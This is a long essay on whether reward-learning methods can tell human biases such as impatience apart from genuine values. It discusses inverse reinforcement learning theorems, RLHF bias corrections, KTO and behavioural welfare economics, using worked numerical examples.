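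Their extreme example is a person who always chooses cake over a painful early death. This person might still be happiest if death were the only option, less happy eating cake when death was also on offer, and least happy choosing death when cake was available. Asking which set of options they would rather face wouldn't reveal this, because they want to have no alternative to death, and being given that choice provides one.

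The general theorem covers any collection of menus and any pattern of choices from them. For any menu in the collection, some account of the person's happiness makes all their choices rational and makes that menu the best one for them. This is because a choice only compares options on the same menu. If everything on one menu made the person a thousand units happier, they would still make the same choices.

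Common sense is enough to reject the cake story, and Kőszegi and Rabin don't mean anyone to believe it. They want economists to notice their reliance on common sense, because in other cases it doesn't give an answer. In experiments, most people choose 11 dollars for themselves and 25 for a stranger over 10 dollars each, which seems to show that they don't mind getting less than the stranger. But they may mind a good deal and take the 11 because they would feel even worse about costing the stranger 15 dollars. When George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people how satisfied they would be with various settlements of a conflict, people were less satisfied when the other side got more and their own share stayed the same.

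The theorem also allows a third reading of the person who takes 100 today. On Reading C, the planner is rational and the person likes money in the ordinary way, but finds waiting unpleasant when the 100 is in easy reach. They are happiest when only the 110 is on offer, less happy taking the 100 when both are, and least happy turning the 100 down. Taking the 100 is not a mistake for this person, but an assistant would help them most by keeping the offer out of sight. So even if someone has made no error, it doesn't follow that an assistant should leave their options alone.

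### How one assumption can reveal a mistake

Kőszegi and Rabin think we can learn from choices, and their best example shows how much a little added information can help. A woman is betting on a fair coin. After three heads in a row, she turns down a bet that pays 120 on heads and 90 on tails, and takes one that pays 85 on heads and 120 on tails. The first bet pays 105 on average and the second pays 102.50. After three tails, she does the same with heads and tails swapped. When she has seen no flips, she picks the better bet.

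If we assume that past coin flips don't change how much she likes money, only her beliefs can explain the switch. She thinks tails is due after three heads, a mistake known as the *gambler's fallacy*. If she cares only about her average winnings, she must put the chance of tails above 54 percent.

Once an observer has found the mistake, they can use it to infer what the woman prefers. Suppose that after three heads she is offered two bets. One pays 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails, and the other pays 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. She takes the first. Because she expects tails, she thinks she is choosing 4 oranges over 5 apples, so the sensible conclusion is that she prefers oranges. An observer who insisted that she was rational might conclude instead that she likes less fruit after a run of heads. Kőszegi and Rabin write in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*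 that preferences can be "revealed by behavior, even when they are not implemented by behavior".

We can use the same knowledge to help her. Suppose she could instead bet on a fresh coin, with stakes one dollar worse in one outcome of each bet. She would choose well and win $104.50 on average, compared with $102.50 from choosing badly on the old coin. If she could pick the coin herself, she might well pick the old one, because it seems more predictable to her.

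Someone defending the woman's rationality can still explain all her choices by supposing that she enjoys betting on tails after heads. Kőszegi and Rabin reply that this defender has to invent each taste after seeing the behaviour, whereas assuming the gambler's fallacy lets us predict what she will do with new coins and new prizes. That is a good reason to prefer the gambler's fallacy as an explanation, but it relies on a judgement about what makes a good explanation as well as on her choices.

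Using the same method to separate Reading A from Reading B would require assuming that how much people like money doesn't depend on whether it arrives at once. That would exclude Reading B, but only because the assumption is the denial of Reading B. The assumption about coins was modest because the woman's belief that coins have a memory is false, whereas no comparable fact contradicts someone who would rather have 100 today.

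Behaviour can, however, help show a narrower mistake, which is mispredicting one's own choices. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a test in which people who will later choose between candy and an apple first attach a penny to either one. Someone who puts the penny on the apple and then eats the candy has probably mispredicted their own behaviour. The test assumes only that people prefer more money to less. In the present example, the person would decide today whether to attach a bonus of 1 to taking the 100 on day 30 or to waiting for the 110, and would remain free to choose either on day 30. A person who fits Reading B knows that they will take the 100 and puts the bonus there. A person with present bias who doesn't know about it puts the bonus on waiting, takes the 100 anyway and loses the bonus. The test can show that people were wrong about what they would do, but it is harder to establish that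 they were wrong to do it, as Kőszegi and Rabin admit about the candy.

This problem is related to David Hume's point that no set of facts about what *is* entails a conclusion about what *ought* to be. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies the point to every alignment method that learns from data on human choices. It considers the reply that we could adopt a framework of values first, then use the data to fill in the details, but objects that even assuming human values take the form of a utility function is a hidden commitment about values. That is true, but some such commitments are less doubtful than others. Hardly anyone would dispute the commitment about coins, which was enough to find out which fruit the woman liked.

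### Would watching people in more situations help?

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning can resolve one kind of ambiguity. If an agent always acts optimally, its behaviour in a single environment may fit many reward functions, but observing it in enough different environments rules out nearly all of them. (The remaining ambiguity, such as whether to measure reward in units or in hundreds, is harmless.) This works only if the agent is known to be optimal. When the planner is unknown, observing more environments doesn't help, because *π* already covers every situation the person could face and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still holds.

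New kinds of situation can still refute particular readings. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example of the kind to look for. Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after that has a reward of 30. The agent divides any reward *t* steps away by 1 + *t*. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, which is better than going home for 0. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home looks better.

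The agent's behaviour then depends on how it plans. A *resolute* agent sticks to its original plan and exercises. A *naive* agent buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A *sophisticated* agent foresees that it would go home, so it never buys the membership. All three have the same reward function and discount in the same way.

In a similar test, the person with the 100 and the 110 could be offered a lock today that commits them to the 110 on day 31 and removes the chance to take the 100 on day 30. On a sophisticated version of Reading A, they expect to give in without the lock, so they would pay up to about 5 for it. On a naive version, they expect to wait anyway and would pay nothing. On Reading B, they would refuse the lock even if it were free, because the pleasure of taking the 100 on the spot is worth 92.5 to them today, while the locked 110 is worth only 80.6.

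Paying for the lock therefore refutes Reading B in its present form, but not every reading on which there is no error. A rational person who takes a small pleasure in restricting their own choices will buy the lock too. Refusals are just as hard to interpret. Kőszegi and Rabin describe someone who would be happier without a temptation but never removes it, because removing it would be a humiliating admission of weakness. This person is fully rational, yet in simple settings behaves just like someone who naively expects to resist.

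Skalse and Abate prove that even an observer who knew Reading A was right, down to the figures of 0.8 and 0.99, might not be able to work out what the person would do without the bias. From the person's choices, the observer learns that waiting has a weight of 87.1. That weight might come from 110 tomorrow, or from 87.1 worth of satisfaction right now at being patient and nothing tomorrow. Without the present bias, the person should wait in the first case, where waiting is worth 108.9, and take the 100 in the second. In nearly every environment, whatever the true reward function, there is another that produces the same biased behaviour but calls for different behaviour once the bias is gone. The theorem concerns one environment at a time, and combining several might narrow the possibilities. Assuming that the person cares only about money here would also narrow them.

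An observer who can intervene can detect at least some biases better than one who only watches. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a simulated user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of success, like someone trying out slot machines. One kind of user misperceives results at a fixed rate. If an option succeeds 40 percent of the time and this user mistakes half of its failures for successes, the user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option really succeeds 70 percent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the actions can do no better than guess which user it is watching, and their classifiers were right 50 percent of the time.

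Another kind of user has confirmation bias, and discounts failures more heavily the more they already believe in an option. The observer can force an option to fail several times in a row. An unbiased user soon gives up on it, while a biased user keeps choosing it. In the simulations, 16 to 27 rounds were enough to tell them apart reliably. Biechy and colleagues concede that 16 forced failures would drive a real customer away, and say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. They also stress that the guarantee holds only within the class of users they assumed, and the same intervention can reveal nothing about a user who misperceives results at a fixed rate.

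An experimenter can detect the mistakes of the gambler and the user with confirmation bias because both have false beliefs about the world, and the experimenter can arrange outcomes that contradict those beliefs. The person who takes 100 today over 110 later believes nothing false about either payment, so no sequence of rigged outcomes would lead them to correct a belief about the amounts.

Behaviour can also reveal a bias when researchers already have a good theory of how it works. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) starts from a formal model of how people ration attention while planning, and infers from their actions what they tend not to pay attention to. The method worked on small artificial problems and in a driving simulator with real traffic scenarios. The paper also showed that standard inverse reinforcement learning sometimes fails to capture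 how people with limited attention behave. But there is little dispute about what drivers want, so overlooking a cyclist is plainly a mistake rather than a sign that the driver doesn't care about cyclists.

### Would looking inside the brain help?

Two people can behave identically for different reasons, and there should be a corresponding difference inside their heads. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this idea in an appendix about poker.

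Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has two kings, and the shared cards include a king and two tens, so she has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is very unlikely, but he has been playing as if he did. Alice can either fold or call and compare hands, and she calls.

Alice may be calling because she wants Bob's money and, having worked out the odds from the cards, expects to win. Or she may be calling because she is attracted to Bob, has concluded from his manner that he has the tens, and wants him to enjoy a big win. Her action is the same in both cases, even though the two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand.

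If Alice were a computer program, one could read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* one half. A reader could tell the two versions apart from their code, but not from a record of this one call.

But it is plain only because the variables have helpful names such as "card estimate" and "player estimate". If the names were random strings, or if there were no names, as with neurons, a reader would have to work out what each quantity stands for, which was the original problem.

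Suppose a scanner found a signal in the brain of the person with the 100 that was 25 percent stronger for money available at once. The stronger signal would be the extra reward on Reading B and the bias on Reading A. To decide between them, a neuroscientist would need to know whether that part of the brain registers how good things are or only pushes the person towards choosing them, and would have to settle which kind of signal counts as what the person wants. Brain evidence would therefore inform the choice between A and B without settling it. It can do a lot to exclude accounts like the indifferent planner, because if scans show the brain weighing sums against delays, the person isn't just reading answers off a list.

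### How people read one another

This argument can seem to deny that people can recognise errors from behaviour, which they do every day. Anyone who watches a man pat his pockets outside his front door knows that he wants to get in and has forgotten his keys, not that he enjoys patting his pockets.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so people can't have learned those assumptions from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call them *normative assumptions* and hope a small number of them would let a system learn the rest from data.

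*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which designers label a few examples as biases or preferences and specify that people are at least weakly rational. Once the system can roughly identify a preference, it can learn from the novels, psychology papers and encyclopedia articles in which people discuss their own and one another's motives. Without the labels, those texts are just more behaviour, and a system could predict every word of a dishonest politician's speech without learning whether to believe any of it.

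In the pessimistic scenario, a few labels are not enough, because biases and preferences don't form two distinct groups. Armstrong argues that letting an irrelevant number affect what one will pay is formally very close to a taste, and quite unlike other biases such as hindsight bias. A system that generalised from a few labelled examples would therefore go wrong as soon as it met new cases. Making the system more intelligent wouldn't help, just as it wouldn't help with sorting photographs if half the labels were wrong.

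Today's language models were trained on all of those texts, and they can explain the man with no keys as well as anyone. This is some evidence for the optimistic scenario where people agree. But people disagree about the person who takes 100 today. Some would call it weakness and others would call it living a little, and the texts contain both opinions. If a designer labels the case as an example of bias, the designer has given the system the answer. Without a label, the answer will depend on how the system happens to generalise from other cases.

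Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's essay, suggests using people's approval as a second source of evidence. People may take the 100 yet approve of an assistant that would have waited, and this gap might show where the bias lies. The idea is promising because people tend to be more patient in what they endorse than in what they do. But approval is also behaviour, so it is already part of *π*. An observer who trusts the approval over the choice assumes that people see their own interests more clearly when they judge than when they act.

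## What do existing reward-learning methods assume about shared tendencies?

Despite the impossibility theorem, researchers build systems that learn rewards from behaviour by making an assumption about the planner. That assumption often determines whether the system will treat a shared tendency as a value or an error before it has seen any data. The assumption is easy to miss because it tends to be part of a formula that seems to be a harmless allowance for human carelessness.

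### The Boltzmann formula

The most common assumption is that people are *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that they choose better options more often and slip only at random. Write *Q*(*a*) for how good option *a* is for the person, counting everything that follows from it. The probability that they choose *a* is then

P(*a*) = exp(*β* × *Q*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*β* × *Q*(*b*))

where the sum runs over every option *b* on offer. The number *β* measures how reliable the person is. At *β* = 0 they choose at random, and as *β* grows they come closer to always taking the best option. (This *β* has nothing to do with the present-bias factor of 0.8 in the last section, for which economists happen to use the same letter.)

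With two options, a learner can run the formula backwards to get values from choices:

*Q*(A) − *Q*(B) = (1/*β*) × ln(P(A) / P(B))

Suppose the person from the last section takes 100 today over 110 tomorrow on 80 occasions out of 100. With *β* = 1, the learner infers that 100 today is better for them by ln 4, or about 1.39. Halving *β* doubles the difference to 2.77, but no positive *β* changes its sign. Under this formula, nobody picks the worse of two options more than half the time, so the learner infers that whatever people usually choose is best for them. The formula allows for random mistakes, but the learner interprets a mistake that nearly everyone makes in the same direction as a value.

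The values a learner infers depend on what the designer lets the reward function include. Suppose the same person also chooses 110 in 31 days over 100 in 30 days on 80 occasions out of 100. If the reward can depend on whether money arrives at once, the learner infers Reading B, in which this person enjoys getting money immediately. If the reward can depend only on the amount, the learner infers that the person doesn't care about the extra 10, because they took the 110 in exactly half of all the choices. Both conclusions are wrong if the person really has present bias and an ordinary liking for money.

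Chatbot developers commonly use the two-option version. Human raters compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit a score to each answer so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer the raters prefer. Any leaning that most raters share therefore raises the scores of the answers it favours.

### Writing the bias in by hand

A designer who thinks that human impatience is a mistake can build it into the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for simulated people looking for lunch on a small street map. The planner divides the value of anything *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* sets how steeply the person discounts. The simulated person can be naive or sophisticated about their future choices, and can have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop is open. The learning algorithm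 computes the probability of many combinations of these settings and restaurant preferences, given the route the person took.

In one test, the learner saw the same person on three days. The person ended up at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, on a day when they took a longer route that avoided passing the doughnuts. A learner that assumed no present bias concluded that the person preferred doughnuts, and could explain the detour only as noise. The full learner assigned a 59 percent probability to the person preferring the café. The detour is the same kind of evidence as the lock in the last section, since a person who goes out of their way to avoid a temptation has probably foreseen giving in to it.

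Evans and colleagues couldn't check what the walker really preferred, so they compared the learner's conclusions with human judgements. Of 50 people who saw the same three days, 54 percent thought the walker preferred the café, give or take 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split. In another experiment, 120 people rated explanations for a single walk, and rated giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. But they had first seen two days that suggested the walker liked the café. When other participants had no such history and wrote their own explanations, they mentioned false beliefs or plain preferences more often than temptation. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority for later work. Their experiments show that the learner interprets people's behaviour roughly as other people do, but don't test whether impatience belongs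 in the planner, because the researchers had put it there.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) ran the whole experiment in simulation, without human judges. They started from the standard equation for rational planning, in which a situation's value is the highest achievable sum of the immediate reward and the discount factor *γ* times the value of the next situation. They then altered one term at a time to produce eight kinds of irrational planner, including ones that discounted the future too steeply, looked only a few steps ahead, were over-optimistic or gave extra weight to losses. Each simulated person had one of 64 possible reward functions, and the researchers measured how much probability a learner gave to the true one after watching that person act.

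When the learner knew which bias a person had, every bias except loss aversion, seven of the eight, could make the person's reward function easier to infer than a perfectly rational person's. A driving simulation shows how a bias can help. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars whether or not they badly want to go fast, so the learner can infer almost nothing about what they want. A driver who plans only three steps ahead merges unless they care a lot about speed, in which case they swerve off the road to overtake. With four possible reward functions, a learner needs two bits to identify the right one. It got about one bit from the short-sighted driver and less than a hundredth of a bit from the far-sighted one.

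When the learner wrongly assumed Boltzmann-rationality, it could do worse than by ignoring the behaviour and keeping its initial guess. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further off. The Boltzmann learner infers that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the larger one.

These are strong reasons to model a bias correctly once someone has established that it is a bias, but Chan and colleagues decided what counted as a bias when they set up the simulation. Their "rational" person also discounts the future, by 1 percent per step in the random environments, and only a person who discounts more than that counts as short-sighted. Their loss-averse person shrinks large gains and losses and multiplies every loss by a constant *c*. They note that this is mathematically equivalent to planning rationally with a different reward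 function, in which losses are worse. The simulated person would act the same way under either description, so a learner scored as wrong for inferring a strong dislike of losses would have been right if the experimenters had labelled that second function the true reward.

Chan and colleagues did not use real people because volunteers' reports of their own reward functions might be biased, like their behaviour. If researchers tried to predict those reports from behaviour and guessed wrongly about the reports' biases, they would "remain deluded about the subjects' true preferences".

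### Learning the planner from data

If nobody knows which biases people have, perhaps a system could learn the planner as well as the reward. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using a neural network in place of a fixed planner. In their example of why guessing the bias is dangerous, a graduate student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, works through several nights and misses the deadline. A system that assumed steep discounting, when the real problem was underestimating the work, might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night. It might then delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

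The impossibility theorem rules out learning both what a person wants and how they plan without any assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They then tried two further assumptions separately. In one version, the system is given the person's rewards for some tasks and learns how the person plans from those tasks. In the other, it is given no rewards, and the researchers assumed that the person is close to optimal. They built this in by first training the network to imitate a perfect planner, then training it further on the person's behaviour.

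Shah and colleagues tested both versions on 12 kinds of simulated person moving around mazes, including naive, sophisticated, short-sighted and overconfident ones. They measured what share of the available reward an ideal planner would collect if it pursued the inferred reward function. The version with some known rewards averaged 89.5 percent, and the version that assumed near-optimality averaged 86.4 percent. The same network averaged 79.7 percent when it assumed Boltzmann-rationality and 67.0 percent when it assumed perfect rationality. Learning the planner therefore helped, but using a neural network as the planner lowered the scores. For simulated people who made no mistakes, an exact planner reached 98 percent and the networks about 87. Shah and colleagues concluded that, at least for the foreseeable future, designers would need to combine learning from data with what they already know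 about human biases.

Their appendix describes a version that skipped the initial training on perfect planning, so nothing pushed it towards treating people as sensible. When the person it watched was optimal, this version predicted 72 percent of their moves in new mazes, compared with 64 percent for the version that had the training. But its inferred rewards were worth only 2.6 percent of the maximum, compared with 88.5 percent for the other version. An engineer would naturally test reward learners by how well they predict behaviour, and could therefore choose the one that had learned almost nothing about what the person wanted.

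Neither assumption helps much in deciding whether a disputed tendency is an error or a value. To learn the planner from tasks with known rewards, someone must already have decided what people want in those tasks. For a task about saving, that includes how much next year matters to them. The assumption of near-optimality favors treating the tendency as a value. The network starts out treating every choice as correct and moves away from that only as far as needed to fit the data, and a taste for immediacy fits the data as well as present bias does.

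### Why correcting impatience takes more than serving it

Skalse and Abate worked out how much a learner can discover about a person's rewards when the designer knows exactly how that person discounts future rewards. They assumed that the person makes Boltzmann-style mistakes, that tasks always end, and that the learner has unlimited data. They proved theorems and ran no experiments.

The Boltzmann formula depends only on differences in value between options, so if every option in some situation became 5 units better, the person would behave exactly as before. Skalse and Abate prove that, for naive and sophisticated agents, this is the only ambiguity. Two reward functions produce the same behaviour if and only if, within each situation, switching from one to the other changes every option's value by the same amount.

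This is harmless if the assistant plans in the same environment and discounts the way its user does, because all the candidate reward functions then lead to the same behaviour. But if the assistant tries to plan without the user's present bias, the candidates can lead to different behaviour, as the last section explained.

A learner can therefore learn to satisfy a person's impatient preferences from their behaviour alone, but it needs extra information to correct for the impatience. This gives engineers a practical reason to leave impatience in, whether or not people value it. Designers are probably usually wrong about how a person discounts future rewards, but Skalse and Abate leave that case for later work.

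### Training on human feedback

Two methods for training language models start from the same psychology of gains and losses but treat it in opposite ways. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses it to design the training objective. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists who developed prospect theory. KTO needs only a good or bad label for each answer, rather than a comparison between two answers. It scores each answer against a reference point, which is roughly how far the model has moved from its original behaviour on average. It passes the result through an S-shaped curve, so a very good answer counts for little more than a good one. Separate weights for good and bad answers set the degree of loss aversion.

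The method can model loss aversion by giving bad answers more weight than good ones, but by default the two weights are equal, so there is no loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that training generally went best when good answers carried between 1 and 1.5 times the weight of bad ones, after adjusting for the number of each, which is the reverse of loss aversion. They suggest that most tests reward producing good answers more than avoiding bad ones, and that a loss-averse setting might suit a task such as preventing toxic language.

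The researchers tested KTO on standard tests and by having judges, mostly the language model GPT-4, decide which answers were better. KTO did at least as well as a leading method based on comparisons, and it raised the score on one set of mathematics problems from 40.0 to 53.5 percent. This is good evidence that the curve helps with training. It isn't evidence about whether people are right to mind losses more than gains, because the researchers chose the weights by test scores and would have chosen different weights for other tests.

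Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove a result similar to Skalse and Abate's. Suppose a rater's true scores for two answers are 1 and 3, with the reference point at zero. Scores of −3 and −1 would lead to the same comparisons, but both answers would be losses instead of gains. A system that learns only from comparisons can't distinguish these cases, so it can't determine how much loss aversion should matter.

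*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* lists loss aversion and steep discounting among the biases that may distort feedback, and sets out to remove such distortions. The method keeps the Boltzmann formula but gives each piece of feedback its own *β*. A second language model estimates the probability *D* that the rater's choice reflects a bias, and then

*β* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*θ* − *D*)))

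where *θ* is a threshold and *k* sets how sharply trust falls around it. With *θ* = 0.5 and *k* = 10, for example, a choice with *D* = 0.1 gets a *β* of 0.98, and one with *D* = 0.9 gets 0.02. At a *β* that low, the formula predicts nearly even odds whatever the scores are, so the training almost ignores the choice.

The researchers tested this on about 29,000 questions written to provoke cognitive biases. Simulated raters preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained with the adjustable *β* gave the answer marked correct 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 42.4 percent before training. Models trained on the same feedback with a fixed *β* did so about 1.7 percent of the time.

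What counts as an error in this experiment depends on both the answer key and the judging model. For some biases, the model tended to pick the wrong answer as the biased one, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find these cases and reverse the model's judgments. This is reasonable for the eight biases in their smaller dataset, which include the gambler's fallacy and other mistakes about probability or evidence. The eight don't include impatience, loss aversion or concern for status, and it is hard to see where an answer key for those would come from.

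The method also ignores suspect feedback rather than correcting it, so it has to learn the right answer from the raters who resisted the bias. When the simulated raters preferred biased answers five times out of six, accuracy fell to 53.5 percent. If nearly everyone shares a tendency, there might be too few dissenting raters to learn from.

Feedback that looks like a taste or a bias may instead reflect a belief about the machine. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar et al. (2025) describe a rater comparing two drives to the same place, a quick one along the edge of a cliff and a slow one well away from it. Suppose the rater prefers the slow one. The standard formula adds up the rewards for what happened in each drive, and since both cars arrived safely, the learner has to infer that the rater dislikes driving near cliffs. But the rater may only doubt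 that this car can follow the edge safely every time. In an experiment, Dandekar et al. found that changing what people believed about the machine's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. A learner could therefore mistake doubts about one machine for risk aversion and apply the same caution to a machine that doesn't need it.

### Mistakes that experience removes

Another way to separate errors from values is to wait, because people often stop making mistakes as they learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied what an observer can infer from watching someone learn a task, such as a viewer finding out which kinds of film they like. They assumed that the learner's mistakes fade over time. Their results are theorems and conjectures, with no experiments.

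In one version, the observer knows only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then discover the best option but not how much better it is. Someone who always watches thrillers may love thrillers and hate everything else, or may like everything equally. In the other version, the person's mistakes follow the Boltzmann model and their reward estimates converge on the true values. The observer can then approximately recover the whole reward function by counting how often the person picks each option and inverting the Boltzmann formula.

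This amounts to a rule that a tendency is an error if experience removes it and a value otherwise. The rule agrees with common sense about the sports card traders who stopped being reluctant to trade their cards. But it would class a lifetime of undersaving as a value, since most people save for retirement only once and get little chance to practise.

Some mistakes also prevent people from learning to correct them. Biechy and colleagues simulated users with confirmation bias, who tend to overlook an option's failures once they believe in it. With some probability, such a user settles on a worse option and never leaves it. After 1,000 rounds in one simulation, the biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones. An observer who took persistence as a sign of value would conclude that the users who got stuck liked the worse option.

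An observer can expose this bias by forcing the favoured option to fail, as the last section described. No one knows whether an observer could detect it just by watching.

### Why agreement between algorithms is weak evidence

Running a second algorithm on the same data is a poor check on what a system has inferred if both algorithms use the Boltzmann formula, because they have to agree. Given enough choices by someone who takes the 100 today 80 percent of the time, any sound method based on that formula will infer that 100 today is better by ln 4 / *β*, whether the person enjoys having money at once or has present bias and regrets the choice every month.

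The algorithms would almost certainly agree whether or not people valued immediacy. Since agreement is equally likely either way, a designer who started out thinking the two explanations were equally likely should still think so afterwards. Agreement does help to rule out programming errors and flukes in a small sample. But using several algorithms removes only the errors that differ among them and leaves the one they share, just as pooling data from many people leaves a mistake they all make.

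In the experiment on biased feedback, the researchers trained four comparison models with *β* fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, and a fifth with a random *β* for each question. All five scored about 1.7 percent. A designer without the answer key would have seen the five models agree closely, and might well have trusted them.

Agreement with human judges has the same weakness when the judges share the assumption. The people who explained the walk past the doughnut shop as a lapse probably got that idea from everyday beliefs about temptation, as did the researchers who programmed it in. A language model that flags biased answers presumably learned its idea of bias from human writing.

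### Varying the error model

A better check is for the designer to refit the reward function to the same data under several different models of how people make mistakes, then see which conclusions stay the same.

Judging by their choices, the person who takes 100 today over 110 tomorrow gives money on the spot 1.25 times the weight of money arranged in advance. We can't tell from those choices how much of the difference is present bias and how much is real enjoyment. If the designer assumes a present-bias factor of 0.9, the bias accounts for a ratio of 1/0.9, and enjoyment must account for the remaining 1.25 × 0.9 = 1.125. In each row below, 110 tomorrow is worth 108.9 to the person once the bias is removed.

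| Assumed present-bias factor | Inferred worth of 100 today | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no bias) | 125.0 | Take the 100 |
| 0.9 | 112.5 | Take the 100 |
| 0.8 | 100.0 | Wait |
| 0.7 | 87.5 | Wait |

The advice changes when the assumed factor falls below about 0.87, so the decision depends on the error model. The designer would have missed this by comparing only two Boltzmann learners, because they would have agreed. Other conclusions hold in every row, such as that the person prefers more money to less and discounts by a further 1 percent a day.

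Chan and colleagues ran a check of this kind on simulated people. When they gave the learner the right type of bias at the wrong strength, or the wrong type of short-sightedness, in many cases it still inferred rewards much more accurately than when it assumed Boltzmann-rationality. This is encouraging for designers who know only roughly how people go wrong. But Chan and colleagues could check the inferences for accuracy because they had chosen the true rewards. A designer working with real people doesn't know the true rewards, and so can check only whether the inferences are stable.

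Whether a tendency passes the stability check depends on which error models are on the list. The discount of 1 percent a day passes because in every row it counts as part of what the person wants. It would fail if the designer added a planner for which all discounting is a mistake. Even the liking for money would fail if the designer added the reversed planner from the last section, which reliably does the opposite of what the person wants. Failing the check doesn't make something an error. The inferred enjoyment of immediate money ranges from a premium of 25 percent to a penalty of 12.5 percent, so the data don't settle it, and some people may enjoy immediate money a great deal.

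The check also favors the user's own choices. The first row assumes no bias and lets the reward include a taste for immediacy, so under that row whatever this person chooses between dated payments counts as correct. An assistant that overruled its user only when every row agreed would never overrule them on such a choice. To correct any of these choices, the designer has to remove the first row, which, as with Reading B in the last section, means assuming an answer to whether the taste for immediacy is an error or a value.

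## Should choices be respected, made consistent, or judged by well-being?

Since behaviour alone can't show whether a shared tendency is an error, a designer needs a further assumption. Economists have argued for years about which assumption to use, because governments face much the same problem when they tax cigarettes or set pension rules. Most of their proposals are either to defer to people's choices, to correct those choices until they are consistent, or to judge by how well people's lives go instead.

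### Respecting choices

In traditional welfare economics, someone who would choose a salad over a sandwich is better off with the salad. This works only if people choose consistently. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a field experiment in which workers chose a free snack to be delivered at a set time the following week. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, even though the delivery time was the same.

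In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel published a rule for such cases. Option *x* is *unambiguously better* than option *y*, written *x* P\* *y*, if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. This must hold for every menu and every *frame*. A frame is any circumstance of the choice that doesn't affect what the person gets, such as what time of day someone asks.

This rule gives an answer for the person who takes 100 today over 110 tomorrow but plans to wait when both dates are a month away. Suppose they choose between 100 on day 30 and a larger payment on day 31, once today and once on day 30 itself. Each day of delay reduces a payment's value to them by 1 percent, and on day 30 anything that isn't immediate is also multiplied by 0.8. So they will wait for any payment above about 101 (100 / 0.99) when choosing today, but only for one above about 126 (100 / (0.8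 × 0.99)) when choosing on day 30.

| Payment on day 31 | Choice made today | Choice made on day 30 | Which is better under P\*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Take 100 on day 30 | Take 100 on day 30 | 100 on day 30 |
| 110 | Wait | Take 100 on day 30 | No answer |
| 130 | Wait | Wait | 130 on day 31 |

The rule gives no answer between 101 and 126, which is exactly the range in which present bias changes what this person does.

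Bernheim and Rangel's rule gives a ranking, P\*, that can be derived from three requirements. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bernheim, 2016) sets these for any ranking of what is better for a person. The ranking must not contain cycles. If the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, it must put *x* above *y*. If the person has chosen *y* from some menu, it must not put anything else on that menu above *y*. Only P\* meets all three. The second requirement forces the ranking to include every comparison in P\*, and the third forbids any others, because putting *x* above *y* after the person has chosen *y* over *x* would mean that they chose badly. The result depends mostly on the third requirement, which is reasonable only if someone has already removed mistakes from the record of choices.

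Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, accepts Kőszegi and Rabin's point that choices can't identify a person's well-being. He and Rangel therefore define welfare directly by choice. He offers several possible justifications for giving choices this authority: they may be a good proxy for well-being, a general policy of deferring to them may lead to better government, or they may simply deserve respect.

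A rule this cautious can be useful, though an obvious complaint is that it often won't be. Sugden had called it "rather unhelpful", but in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* he concedes that this was unfair. Bernheim gives an example in which the rule helped a good deal. He and two colleagues studied the default contribution rate in workplace pension plans. Employees behaved as if switching away from the default were extremely costly, and the analysts didn't know whether to count that cost as real. But only the employees who switched incurred it, and they were the ones who acted as if it were low, so counting it made surprisingly little difference to which default was best.

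The case of the person with the 100 and the 110 is harder, because the two frames conflict on the choice the assistant has to make. A government that gets no answer can often leave matters alone, but an assistant with permission to accept payments must either take the 100 or let it go.

P\* also depends on an assumption about what people care about. On Reading B, money taken on the spot brings a pleasure that money arranged in advance doesn't, so the two are different goods and the person's choices are consistent. An analyst who accepted Reading B would conclude that taking the 100 on day 30 is better. Bernheim admits that everyone has to make some assumption about this. He advises treating the circumstances of choosing as part of the frame, because otherwise people's own choices would give a planner no guidance about what to choose for them. That is a good practical reason, but it doesn't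 show that Reading B is false.

### Setting aside misunderstood choices

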